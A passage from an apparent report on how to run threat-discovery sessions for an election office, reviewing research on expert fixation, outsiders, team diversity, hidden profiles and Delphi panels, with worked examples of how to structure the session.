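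Showing the list during the first round is a compromise. Letting specialists ask for it when they get stuck fits the results of Chan and colleagues better than putting it on a screen for everybody. But people get stuck at different times, and those who ask early may stop searching their own memories too soon.

If the specialists read the risk list after the first round, they will already have written down their own ideas, and the list can still prompt new ones. The convenor should show a similar number of entries from each part of the office's work, take a five-minute break, and then ask for routes that are not on the risk list or the specialists' own lists. Marking the second-round entries would show whether the list had prompted anything new. Some specialists will have read the risk list before the session, or helped to write it, so the convenor should also invite people who have never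 seen it.

Parts of this advice are directly supported by experiments showing that people copy from examples without meaning to, and that the range of the examples affects the range of their ideas. The recommended order is an inference, because none of these experiments compared reading a list before writing with reading it afterwards, and none used specialists and a real risk list. Nathan Crilly, a design researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Thinking inside the box*, says little is known about how fixation occurs in long professional projects with experienced teams.

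The inference could be wrong. Specialists may know their subjects so well that a list hardly influences them, in which case writing down ideas before seeing it would only produce more duplicates. Missing a route would be a much greater loss, so writing first seems better even if the convenor doubts that fixation affects specialists.

An organisation that runs many sessions could test which order works better. It could invite two people from each background, such as two former clerks, and choose at random which of them reads the existing list before proposing routes and which reads it afterwards. After enough pairs, it could compare how many useful routes each order added to the list.

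## When do outsiders see what experts miss?

Outsiders are most likely to see what experts miss when what is missing is a new goal or a comparison with another field, and they can rarely help when it is a technical fact that only insiders know. Experts may need this help even if they have never seen a risk list, because their own past cases can narrow their ideas much as a list of examples does.

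### The water jars

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 23, 49 and 3 units, and the target was 20. Most people filled the largest jar, poured off 23 units and then poured off 3 twice:

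49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20

Filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker. People overlooked this because they had just solved five problems with the long method. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80 per cent missed the shortcut on problems of this type. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the long method gives 42. Sixty-four per cent failed it, compared with 5 per cent of a group that had skipped the five introductory problems.

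A warning helped people find a short solution. More than half did so when Luchins told them "Don't be blind", according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Extra practice seems to make people do worse, as Crooks and McNeil found in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, although Luchins had noticed no effect from it.

A security engineer with twenty years of practice may still be flexible, because expertise is more than practice with one method. An expert has also seen many situations in which the usual method fails, and may know several others.

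### A checkmate that masters missed

Bilalić and colleagues tested this with chess players, whose official ratings measure expertise unusually well. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move pattern that young players learn early. The other was a less familiar mate in three moves. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and asked them to find the shortest win.

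Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Bilalić and colleagues also gave this second position to 24 weaker players.

| Playing strength | Players | Found the short mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
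| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Two levels above average | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| One level above average | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Average | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

The familiar mate made strong players perform about as well as players three standard deviations below them, whom they would normally beat easily. The groups were small, but a second experiment with 36 other experts and four more typical positions gave a similar result. International masters and grandmasters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent.

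So experts do get stuck, but the best experts get stuck least. The bottom row of the table is just as important to the case for outsiders. The average players had no familiar mate to distract them, but none of them found the short one, so having an open mind didn't make up for lacking the skill.

Experts also underestimate how often other experts miss the better solution. Twelve other strong players saw both solutions and guessed that 74 per cent of masters would find the shorter mate, but only 18 per cent did. This is another reason not to rely on specialists' sense of what they have overlooked.

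The players who failed all kept looking for a shorter win after finding their first answer, and they searched for about as long as the players who succeeded. Eye tracking suggests why this didn't help. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by the same researchers, describes expert players who said they were looking for a better solution while their eyes stayed on the parts of the board that mattered for the first one.

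Something similar could happen to a specialist listing threats, though the effect may be weaker because nobody has asked for a single best answer. A security engineer who has listed an intrusion into the voter register may believe she is considering the whole office when she is still thinking about the register.

In chess, blocking the familiar answer worked much better than looking harder. A 2013 eye-tracking study of 17 experts and 17 novices by Sheridan and Reingold suggests the same. When the familiar move was an obvious mistake, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

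A convenor can copy this with little effort. After the first round, she could ask the specialists to assume that the office has already stopped false notices, cloned voices and intrusions, and to list what could still go wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this with threats, but it still uses the specialists' knowledge, which would be lost if outsiders replaced them.

### Does knowing more make people less flexible?

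The chess results suggest that more expertise brings more flexibility, but some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), 24 students solved word puzzles in which they had to find one word that forms a phrase with each of three others. For PLATE, BROKEN and SHOT, the answer is "glass". Baseball fans tend to think of "home plate", but "home" fits only PLATE and BROKEN.

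On these misleading puzzles, students who knew a lot about baseball solved 15 per cent and the others solved 40 per cent. Each group solved half of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball, so the students who knew baseball weren't worse at puzzles in general. Wiley reported three experiments of this kind in *Expertise as mental set* (1998).

Wiley's study is good evidence that knowledge can lead people to a wrong answer, but weaker evidence about experts at work. Wiley counted people as knowledgeable if they answered at least 15 of 45 questions correctly on a baseball quiz, and wrote the puzzles so that knowledge of baseball would mislead them. Bilalić and colleagues object that the fans were not experts in word puzzles. They make the same objection to a 1995 finding that bartenders and waitresses were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass. A better-controlled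 study in 1997 found the opposite.

An experiment with bridge players is closer to the election session. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play against a computer under changed rules. Changes to the game's deep structure disrupted the experts more than the novices, although the experts still played better overall. AI may similarly change the rules for an election office. The former clerk learned her job when ten thousand plausible letters would have taken an attacker months to write. She knows better than anyone what that many letters would do to the office, but she may also have learned from experience not to expect them.

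*Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) calls this kind of rigidity cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's mental picture of a field has become very stable. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on people's expertise, their working environment and where they direct their attention, so experts can avoid it. If that is right, a security engineer whose opponents change their methods every few months should be less entrenched than a ballot printer whose trade changes slowly. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the mixed results better than a general rule that experts are inflexible.

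### Contest winners from other fields

The best-known evidence that outsiders can help comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems from 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after years of work. Outside solvers won prizes for 49 of the 166, or about 30 per cent.

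One firm could not work out what an unexpected result in its research meant for toxicity, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions to see whether such cases were typical, and received 320 usable replies. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point on this scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, with a standard error of 1.7.

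That effect is small and very uncertain, and it was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The "outsiders" were also mostly trained scientists applying known methods to problems fairly close to their own fields. The average rating was 2.9, which is closer to the middle of a field than to its far side, and 65 per cent of respondents had a doctorate. Nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

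The result is harder to apply because people chose which problems to attempt. Of the 14,659 people who opened a problem, 993 submitted a solution. A biologist who saw no use for her knowledge in a chemistry problem would have closed the page, so the data include mainly outsiders who had reason to think they could help. Jeppesen and Lakhani adjusted for the decision to enter, but they had no distance ratings from people who stayed out. They suspect that success would fall at still greater distances.

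They also found that women who entered were more likely to win than men, and suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident. The same could be true of outsiders.

A convenor who picks two outsiders for a workshop loses this filter. Posting the question publicly would restore it, but would also advertise the topic to people who might want to cause harm. A safer option is to describe the office's work in general terms to trusted people from several fields, and invite those who recognise a problem from their own field.

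Selection also affected which problems were posted. Firms mostly posted problems that their own experts had failed to solve. This makes the contests more relevant to threat discovery, because a convenor is looking for threats that the people who wrote the threat model failed to list. Outsiders should be more useful for what experts have failed to solve or list than for a problem that nobody has tried yet.

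### Carpenters, roofers and skaters

Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided most of the selection problem by making every participant both an insider and an outsider. They telephoned carpenters, roofers and inline skaters, who all use uncomfortable safety gear. They asked each person to suggest an improvement to carpenters' breathing masks, roofers' safety belts and skaters' kneepads, in random order, with up to five minutes for each.

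The final sample had 71 people from each group, who supplied 639 ideas in total. Experienced users of each kind of gear rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. Since the same people supplied both the insider and outsider ideas, a difference in ratings could not simply mean that outsiders were cleverer or more motivated.

Outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel than insiders' and 0.22 less useful. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen outsider's idea would have about a 55 per cent chance of being more novel than a randomly chosen insider's, and about a 56 per cent chance of being less useful. The novelty advantage was larger near the top of the scale, at 0.41 standard deviations around the 85th percentile and close to zero around the 25th.

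The novelty score suits threat discovery better than most because it partly measured how much an idea differed from products already on the market, which is similar to asking whether a route is missing from the threat model. Outsiders' advantage among the top ideas is also encouraging when the goal is to find rare routes.

However, five minutes is enough for little more than a first idea, and insiders with an hour might catch up. Franke and colleagues also could not tell whether outsiders were less stuck in old habits or were simply passing on solutions from their own field. If they were mostly passing on solutions, their field matters a great deal. Franke and colleagues advise looking for fields where the same problem is more extreme or has more serious consequences. For the election office, a suitable outsider might come from an insurance company that has already faced a flood of machine-written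 claims.

### Noticing a route and judging it

Anyone can propose improvements to a kneepad, but some ways of causing harm depend on facts that few people know. A claims manager from the insurance company could suggest that someone might bury an election office in paperwork, but she couldn't know which week the clerk is busy or whether the office could legally set the paperwork aside. She would need the clerk to supply those facts and judge whether the attack would work.

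Thinking of a possible route and judging whether it would work are different skills, and making a list requires both. Suppose an outsider has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular workable route but only a 20 per cent chance of recognising that it would work. An insider might have a 5 per cent chance of thinking of it and a 90 per cent chance of recognising that it would work.

| Who proposes the route | Who judges it | Chance that it is proposed and accepted |
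|---|---|---|
| Insider | Insider | 4.5% |
| Outsider | Outsider | 6% |
| Outsider | Insider | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why outsiders and insiders can do poorly alone and well together. InnoCentive divided the work this way, with outsiders proposing solutions and the firms' own scientists judging them. If even noticing the route takes inside knowledge, as with a weakness in one step of the office's procedures, the outsider's 30 per cent falls to nearly zero and she adds almost nothing.

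The insider's 90 per cent may also be too high. In a third chess experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 players who specialised in one line of play. In the first position a standard plan worked, and in the second a small change ruled it out. All 12 players got both right. The third position kept that change, but another difference made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most players had thought of the right plan and then rejected it.

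Specialists could make the same mistake with AI. The clerk may correctly remember that the office once dismissed a paperwork flood as impossible because nobody could write that many plausible letters. If she rejects the claims manager's idea for that reason, she is relying on a limit that no longer holds. If habit lowers the insider's chance of judging correctly from 90 to 40 per cent, the chance that the outsider's idea survives falls from 27 to 12 per cent.

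A convenor can guard against this by not letting anyone strike out an entry just by saying "that wouldn't work". The person who objects should name the step that would fail and why, such as the cost of writing the letters. Someone who builds language models can then say whether AI has removed that obstacle, which the clerk and the claims manager may not be able to judge.

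## Does a more varied team cover more ground?

A more varied team should cover more ground if its members know different things about the subject. Other differences probably matter much less. The team can still miss a threat that involves combining facts from two specialists if they don't share what they know.

### Three kinds of diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least three things:

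- demographic diversity, such as differences in age, gender, ethnicity or nationality;
- functional diversity, meaning differences in occupation, training or field of knowledge;
- cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem and go about solving it.

A team can have one kind of variety without the others. Two security engineers of different ages and nationalities may list nearly the same threats to an election office because they learned from the same past attacks. The former county clerk and the ballot printer may be the same age and come from the same town, yet each knows things the other doesn't. Two engineers with identical training may think differently if one starts from what an attacker wants and the other from what the office has left unprotected.

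Studies label types of diversity differently. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) counts differences in degree subject as cognitive diversity, although degree subject is also a matter of training. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, use "functional diversity" for differences in how people represent and solve problems, which others would call cognitive diversity.

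### A model in which random teams beat the best

Hong and Page make the best-known theoretical case for variety. In their computer simulation, a problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and solvers try to reach a point with a high value. Each solver has three different numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one step ahead, then four steps, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and they continue until none of them can find a higher value.

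These rules allow 1,320 different solvers. Hong and Page compared the ten that scored best alone with ten picked at random, then repeated the comparison with steps of up to 20. They measured a group's variety by taking each pair of solvers, finding the share of the three positions in which their numbers differed, and averaging across pairs.

| | Ten best solvers | Ten random solvers |
|---|---|---|
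| Group score, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Variety, steps up to 12 | 71% | 91% |
| Group score, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |
| Variety, steps up to 20 | 74% | 94% |

In a typical run, the ten random solvers did better as a group than the ten best solvers, although they averaged slightly lower alone (85.6 against 87.1). The best solvers used similar numbers and tended to get stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank because the larger group of best solvers was more varied.

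Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four main assumptions:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that is stuck gains nothing by trying again;
- every solver misses the best solution from at least one starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver would change it;
- a single solver has the highest average score.

The theorem concerns solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. It states that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best individual solvers from a separate draw of N.

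*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets these assumptions. It has four possible solutions, and the table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Starting solution | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (worth 0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (worth 0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (worth 0.75) | d | c | c |
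| d (worth 1.00) | d | d | d |
| Average result | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best, but ten copies of it still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. From a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves on to c, and Solver 1 finishes at d.

In this example, Solvers 2 and 3 together outperform Solver 1 by the model's measure. They get from a or b to c, so they average 0.81, although they never reach d unless they start there. This contradicts Romaniega's claim that a group without Solver 1 can't outperform it here.

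### What is left after the criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes this, but Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.

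The random draws make this harder to see. Thompson imagines a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all identical. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with just one. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and real people would divide the work, whereas copies of an algorithm would all do the same part of it.

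Thompson also reproduced the simulation's result, but attributed it to randomness rather than variety. Groups with the highest possible variety by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups, when they should have done best if variety were the cause.

Grim, Singer and colleagues found a better explanation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page's measure compares solvers' numbers position by position, so it treats a solver with 1, 2, 3 and a solver with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though they can take the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different steps as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. In this model, a group benefits from covering more methods.

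Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result, with random groups beating groups of the best solvers on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 random problems. But a solver's success on one such problem doesn't predict its success on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best solvers usually did slightly better. At one setting, these groups scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756. Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of steps. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that mixed groups of experts and random solvers did particularly well when everyone searched at the same time.

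The dispute continues. Romaniega sides with Thompson and points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the correct answer, which is implausible for a real committee. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

Hong and Page's theorem therefore gives a convenor no good reason to pick specialists at random or to prefer weaker ones. It also concerns the search for one best solution rather than coverage. But Hong and Page also point out that a group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck. The same reasoning applies to pooled lists, which miss a route only if everyone misses it, so the convenor should look for people who are unlikely to miss the same things.

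### What happens in working teams

Researchers have also compared varied and uniform teams in real organisations. Wallrich and colleagues searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Their study was a registered report, which means a journal accepted the plan before they began to collect data systematically. They also summarise earlier meta-analyses, including those by Hülsheger and colleagues (2009), Bell and colleagues (2011) and van Dijk and colleagues (2012).

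The table gives correlations between diversity and performance. Zero means no linear relationship, and Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything between −.10 and .10 as too small to matter. "Job-related" diversity includes differences in people's function and time in the organisation.

| Meta-analysis | Job-related | Demographic | Cognitive or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hülsheger and colleagues | .15 | −.13 | – |
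| Bell and colleagues | Positive for functional background, at most .10 | Negative for gender and ethnicity, at most .10 in size | – |
| van Dijk and colleagues | .05 | −.02 (not significant) | −.01 (not significant) |
| Wallrich and colleagues | .04 | .01 | .02 |

Hülsheger and colleagues found the strongest relationships, but had only 23 results on diversity. In Wallrich and colleagues' much larger dataset, job-related diversity explained less than 0.2 per cent of the differences in performance. The overall correlation was .024. Most of these figures describe existing teams, so even the small positive ones don't prove that diversity improved performance.

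The four meta-analyses agree fairly well that differences in the work people do are more useful than demographic differences. Hong and Page had themselves warned that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

The results also vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the underlying correlations lie between about −.17 and .22, so diversity seems to help noticeably in some settings and do harm in others. The relationship was slightly more positive when the work was complex or creative, as it is in a threat discovery session. Studies that set out to show an effect of diversity also found stronger relationships than studies that recorded it only in passing, which is a reason to be cautious about the more encouraging results.

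### Why the average doesn't settle the question of coverage

Variety could have a near-zero effect on a team's performance and still have a large effect on its coverage, partly because the two differ so much. Top management teams supplied 43 per cent of the data in the 2024 meta-analysis, and researchers often judged them by how well their companies did. A company's profits are a very poor measure of how many different threats its directors could list.

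Wallrich and colleagues wanted to compare tasks that reward many ideas with tasks that reward one best idea, but could classify only 268 of the 2,638 results this way. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of task. With so few results, this doesn't show that diversity fails to help people produce a wider range of ideas.

A diverse working team brings more knowledge, but its members may misunderstand or distrust one another. A convenor can partly avoid these problems by having specialists write their lists alone, so that they can contribute what they know without having to get along.

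Coverage could rise even if diversity made each person less productive. Suppose there are 40 relevant routes. Any specialist could think of 20 of them. The other 20 are split evenly between four fields, and only people in a route's field could think of it. Each specialist has an independent 50 per cent chance of listing each route they could think of.

| Team of four | Entries written | Distinct routes | Coverage |
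|---|---|---|---|
| Four security engineers | 50 | 23.4 | 59% |
| One person from each field | 50 | 28.8 | 72% |
| One person from each field, each writing 30 per cent less | 35 | 23.4 | 59% |

The first two teams write the same number of entries, and their members are equally good at listing what they know, so counting entries or testing each person separately would show no difference between them. The third team has clearly lower output but covers as much as the engineers. Its list should also include about five routes from fields that none of the engineers could reach.

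The calculation assumes that each field has its own routes. A former clerk and a voter records manager have different job titles but might know nearly the same things about the office, and then inviting both would add little variety. To check, the convenor could ask each candidate which parts of the work they have done themselves, and look for parts that nobody has done.

It also helps in choosing the last team member. A second engineer would add an average of 1.25 security routes, because the first engineer would already have listed half of them. Someone from a fifth field with five routes would add an average of 2.5. The person from the new field is the better choice unless that field has fewer than half as many routes as security. However, a second person from the same background also helps to estimate how many routes are still missing.

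### Rare successes

Averages are a poor guide when a few results matter far more than the rest. Lee Fleming, who studies innovation, analysed more than 17,000 patents and reported in 2004 that inventions were worth less on average when the inventors' fields were further apart. But the value of these inventions also varied more, and the rare breakthroughs were worth more than the best inventions from closely related fields.

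A company that pays for every failed invention may not want this trade. It is more attractive in a threat discovery session, where a bad entry takes a reviewer only a few minutes to reject. If pairing the disinformation researcher with the ballot printer yields nine useless entries and one important route that nobody had listed, the pairing was worthwhile. But the comparison with patents is loose, because people file patents only for ideas they have already developed, and a valuable invention isn't the same as a threat missing from the list.

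Singh and Fleming (2010) compared lone inventors with teams, using more than half a million patents. Lone inventors were less likely to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce something of very little value. The variety of experience in teams explained part of the difference. But better inventors may find collaborators more easily, so collaboration may not have caused the whole difference.

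This is consistent with the finding that people produce more ideas when they work apart. A lone inventor has to choose and develop an idea without help, often for months, whereas people who write separate lists for an hour can still pool them and develop the ideas together. But it is a reason to continue the session after people finish their lists.

### What separate lists can't do

Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diverse groups solve problems better because their members combine their tools, which produces more than a portfolio effect. Pooling separate lists produces only a portfolio effect, so it misses routes that require two people's knowledge.

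Putting both people in a meeting doesn't solve this by itself. In 1985, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of that candidate's good points, so he looked weaker than he was. These groups had the same information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose him.

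Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because people can find the best answer only by putting their separate facts together. The students mostly discussed what they all already knew. This is partly because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, since any of the four can mention it.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile, where each member has only part of the information needed, were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their members' unique facts made better decisions. There was no clear difference between groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer, so typing may prevent production blocking without getting members to share what only they know.

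Specialists may do somewhat better than the students, who had only just read their facts and didn't know who held which ones. Everyone at the election session knows to ask the clerk about the post room. But the specialists' task is harder in another way, because nobody tells a clerk and a model builder that they could identify a threat by combining what they know, whereas the students knew that one of three candidates was the right choice.

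### A route that takes two people

Identifying the paperwork flood as a threat takes both the clerk's knowledge of the busy week and a model builder's knowledge of what AI can write. Neither piece of knowledge is a route to harm by itself, so both specialists may leave theirs out if the convenor asks only for complete routes.

The convenor could therefore ask for ingredients as well, meaning facts about people's own work that they would worry about an attacker knowing. Suppose each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of writing down their half when asked for complete routes, and an 80 per cent chance when asked for ingredients. Suppose also that a reader has a 50 per cent chance of connecting the two halves if both are on the lists.

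| What the convenor asks for | Both halves are on the lists | Someone connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete routes, with no reading round | 9% | 0% |
| Complete routes, then a reading round | 9% | 4.5% |
| Ingredients too, then a reading round | 64% | 32% |

These percentages are guesses, but in this example the reading round helps little unless people have written down the right things to read. Asking for ingredients takes almost no effort, although it will make the lists longer.

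Two experiments support giving people one another's ideas to build on. Kohn, Paulus and Choi (2011) studied combining ideas, and Van Eeckhout, Michinov and Le Rudulier (2025) studied serial electronic brainstorming. A convenor could imitate the serial method by passing the clerk's note about the busy week to one specialist after another and asking each to add a step. The students in these experiments didn't have separate expertise, so it is uncertain how much specialists would gain.

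Another option is to have people talk in pairs. With six pairs talking at once, twelve specialists can all meet each other in 11 ten-minute rounds, which takes just under two hours. Each person would explain what could overwhelm or mislead them at work, and their partner would consider whether AI, or anything else they know about, makes that easier. Nobody has to wait long to speak, and the clerk can explain what they know to the model builder in detail instead of mentioning it briefly to the whole table.

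Researchers don't seem to have tested this format for finding threats, and two hours is a lot of specialists' time. If there is time for only three or four rounds, the convenor should start with pairs in which one person knows the office and the other knows AI, since they are the least likely to have already heard what the other knows.

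## What do Delphi panels add, and what do they filter out?

A Delphi panel lets experts read and respond to one another's reasons anonymously, without meeting. Its later rounds filter out whatever most of the panel rates low, which can include a route that only one expert understands. A convenor who wants coverage can use the panel to collect and explain routes, but shouldn't let the average rating decide which ones stay on the list.

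### The two procedures

The nominal group technique is a format for a meeting, and isn't the same as a nominal group, whose members never meet. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, divides it into four steps:

1. Everyone silently writes down ideas.
2. Members take turns reporting their ideas briefly, and someone records each one.
3. The group discusses every recorded idea, to clarify and evaluate it.
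4. Members vote privately on priorities, and the votes determine the group's decision.

This order avoids much of the production blocking in an ordinary discussion, because people write before they talk. Reporting is still slow in a large group. If twelve specialists each bring ten entries and spend a minute on each one, reporting takes two hours.

Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts. A full version has these steps:

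1. The convenor sends an open question, and each expert answers it alone.
2. She merges the answers into one list without names and sends it back for ratings.
3. She reports the ratings of each item, usually as the median and the range that holds the middle half. Experts whose ratings lie far from the others' reconsider them or explain them in writing.
4. She repeats the third step until the ratings stop changing much.

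The first step, asking open questions, matters most for finding new routes, but only some panels include it, according to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978). The others start with statements or multiple-choice questions that the organisers wrote, so the experts can judge those items but have little chance to add any.

### Do these methods produce more ideas than discussion?

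In 1974, Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq compared the nominal group technique and Delphi with ordinary discussion. Sixty groups of seven people worked on a job description for counsellors who supervise student dormitories. OBrien reports that the Delphi panels had more and better ideas than the discussion groups. Boje and Murnighan (1978) report in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* that the two structured methods produced similar numbers of ideas.

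Delbecq and Van de Ven had invented the nominal group technique themselves, but their result fits the evidence on production blocking, so the advantage over discussion should also hold for specialists.

The comparison doesn't show whether the later steps add anything. Testing that would require comparing a Delphi panel with people who each write one list and then stop. The later steps also had little opportunity to help in this task, because people could list a counsellor's duties without combining what they knew, unlike the clerk and the model builder, who have to.

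Boje and Murnighan used 324 students to test groups of three, seven and eleven. The students estimated numbers, such as the diameter of Jupiter or how many dollar bills weigh a pound, instead of generating ideas. In groups that communicated, each student gave an estimate and a reason, learned what the others had said, and then estimated again, three times in all. Delphi groups exchanged written notes from behind partitions, while the other groups talked. A third set of students reconsidered their estimates alone, and the researchers averaged their answers.

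The table shows the average estimates of Jupiter's diameter (actually 86,800 miles) and the students' confidence across all four questions on a seven-point scale.

| | First estimate (miles) | Third estimate (miles) | Confidence, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal group technique | 154,000 | 198,600 | 3.07 to 3.79 |
| Delphi | 95,990 | 173,100 | 3.52 to 4.21 |
| Alone | 119,600 | 136,600 | 3.05 to 3.46 |

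On the Jupiter question, exchanging views made the groups more confident and less accurate. This is an extreme case, and on one of the other three questions the Delphi groups moved closer to the truth. Across all four questions, Delphi groups and people working alone had significantly smaller errors than groups using the nominal group technique. But the researchers had at most seven groups of each size for each method, and they replaced the nominal group technique's final vote with an average.

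Group size had no effect on accuracy, but that is little help in deciding how many specialists a convenor should invite. An extra person who knows something new improves a list of threats, even if their error doesn't cancel someone else's and so wouldn't improve an average. Members of the eleven-person groups felt less free to contribute than members of the seven-person groups, which would matter in a session.

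### Most of the evidence is about accuracy

Most tests of Delphi have used questions like the one about Jupiter. In 1968, RAND began ten experiments in which groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi panels did better than a plain average of separate individuals' judgments in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. These results are more favourable than O'Brien's conclusion two decades earlier that researchers still hadn't established the method's validity.

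Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original in important ways, including how much the panellists know and what feedback they get. A student who sees only the group's median can move towards it without learning anything, while an expert who reads why a colleague disagrees can use those reasons to decide whether to change an answer. Rowe and Wright therefore thought that a properly run panel might do better than the laboratory versions. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that validation studies are few and often omit relevant details of how the researchers ran them.

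For a threat discovery session, testing Delphi on almanac questions is a bigger problem than testing it on students. Feedback improves an estimate when the people furthest from the truth move the most. A list of routes has no single true value to approach, and it doesn't get longer when people agree. So even a perfect record on almanac questions wouldn't show whether a Delphi panel finds routes that separate lists would miss.

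Panellists sometimes change their answers in later rounds without having learned anything. OBrien cites three studies in which researchers gave panellists invented first-round results, and the panel's average opinion moved towards the invented results. He also cites researchers who found that further rounds provided little useful information beyond a narrower spread of answers. The critic Harold Sackman called the result "specious consensus".

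### How a rating round drops a route

Suppose the twelve specialists rate every route from 1 to 5 for importance, and the convenor drops any route that averages below 3. The clerk gives the paperwork flood a 5 because she knows about the busy week, while the other eleven, who don't, give it a 2. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk gives 5, the other eleven give 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
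| Clerk explains, and four of the others move up to 4 | 2.92 | 2 |
| Clerk gives in and moves down to 3 | 2.08 | 2 |
| The other eleven answer "no judgement" | 5 | 5 |

The flood stays on the list only in the last case. In the second, the exchange of reasons works as intended and the clerk persuades more than a third of her colleagues, yet the flood still falls below the cut-off. The usual summary would also hide her disagreement in the first case, because the middle half of the ratings are all 2 and the panel would appear to agree.

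The request for an explanation gives the clerk a chance to describe the busy week, which an ordinary survey wouldn't, but she can avoid the extra work by changing her rating to match the others'. She may also drop out. OBrien mentions one Delphi study that lost about 80 per cent of its participants and two with return rates of around 30 per cent. If the clerk leaves after the first round, no one left on the panel can defend her entry.

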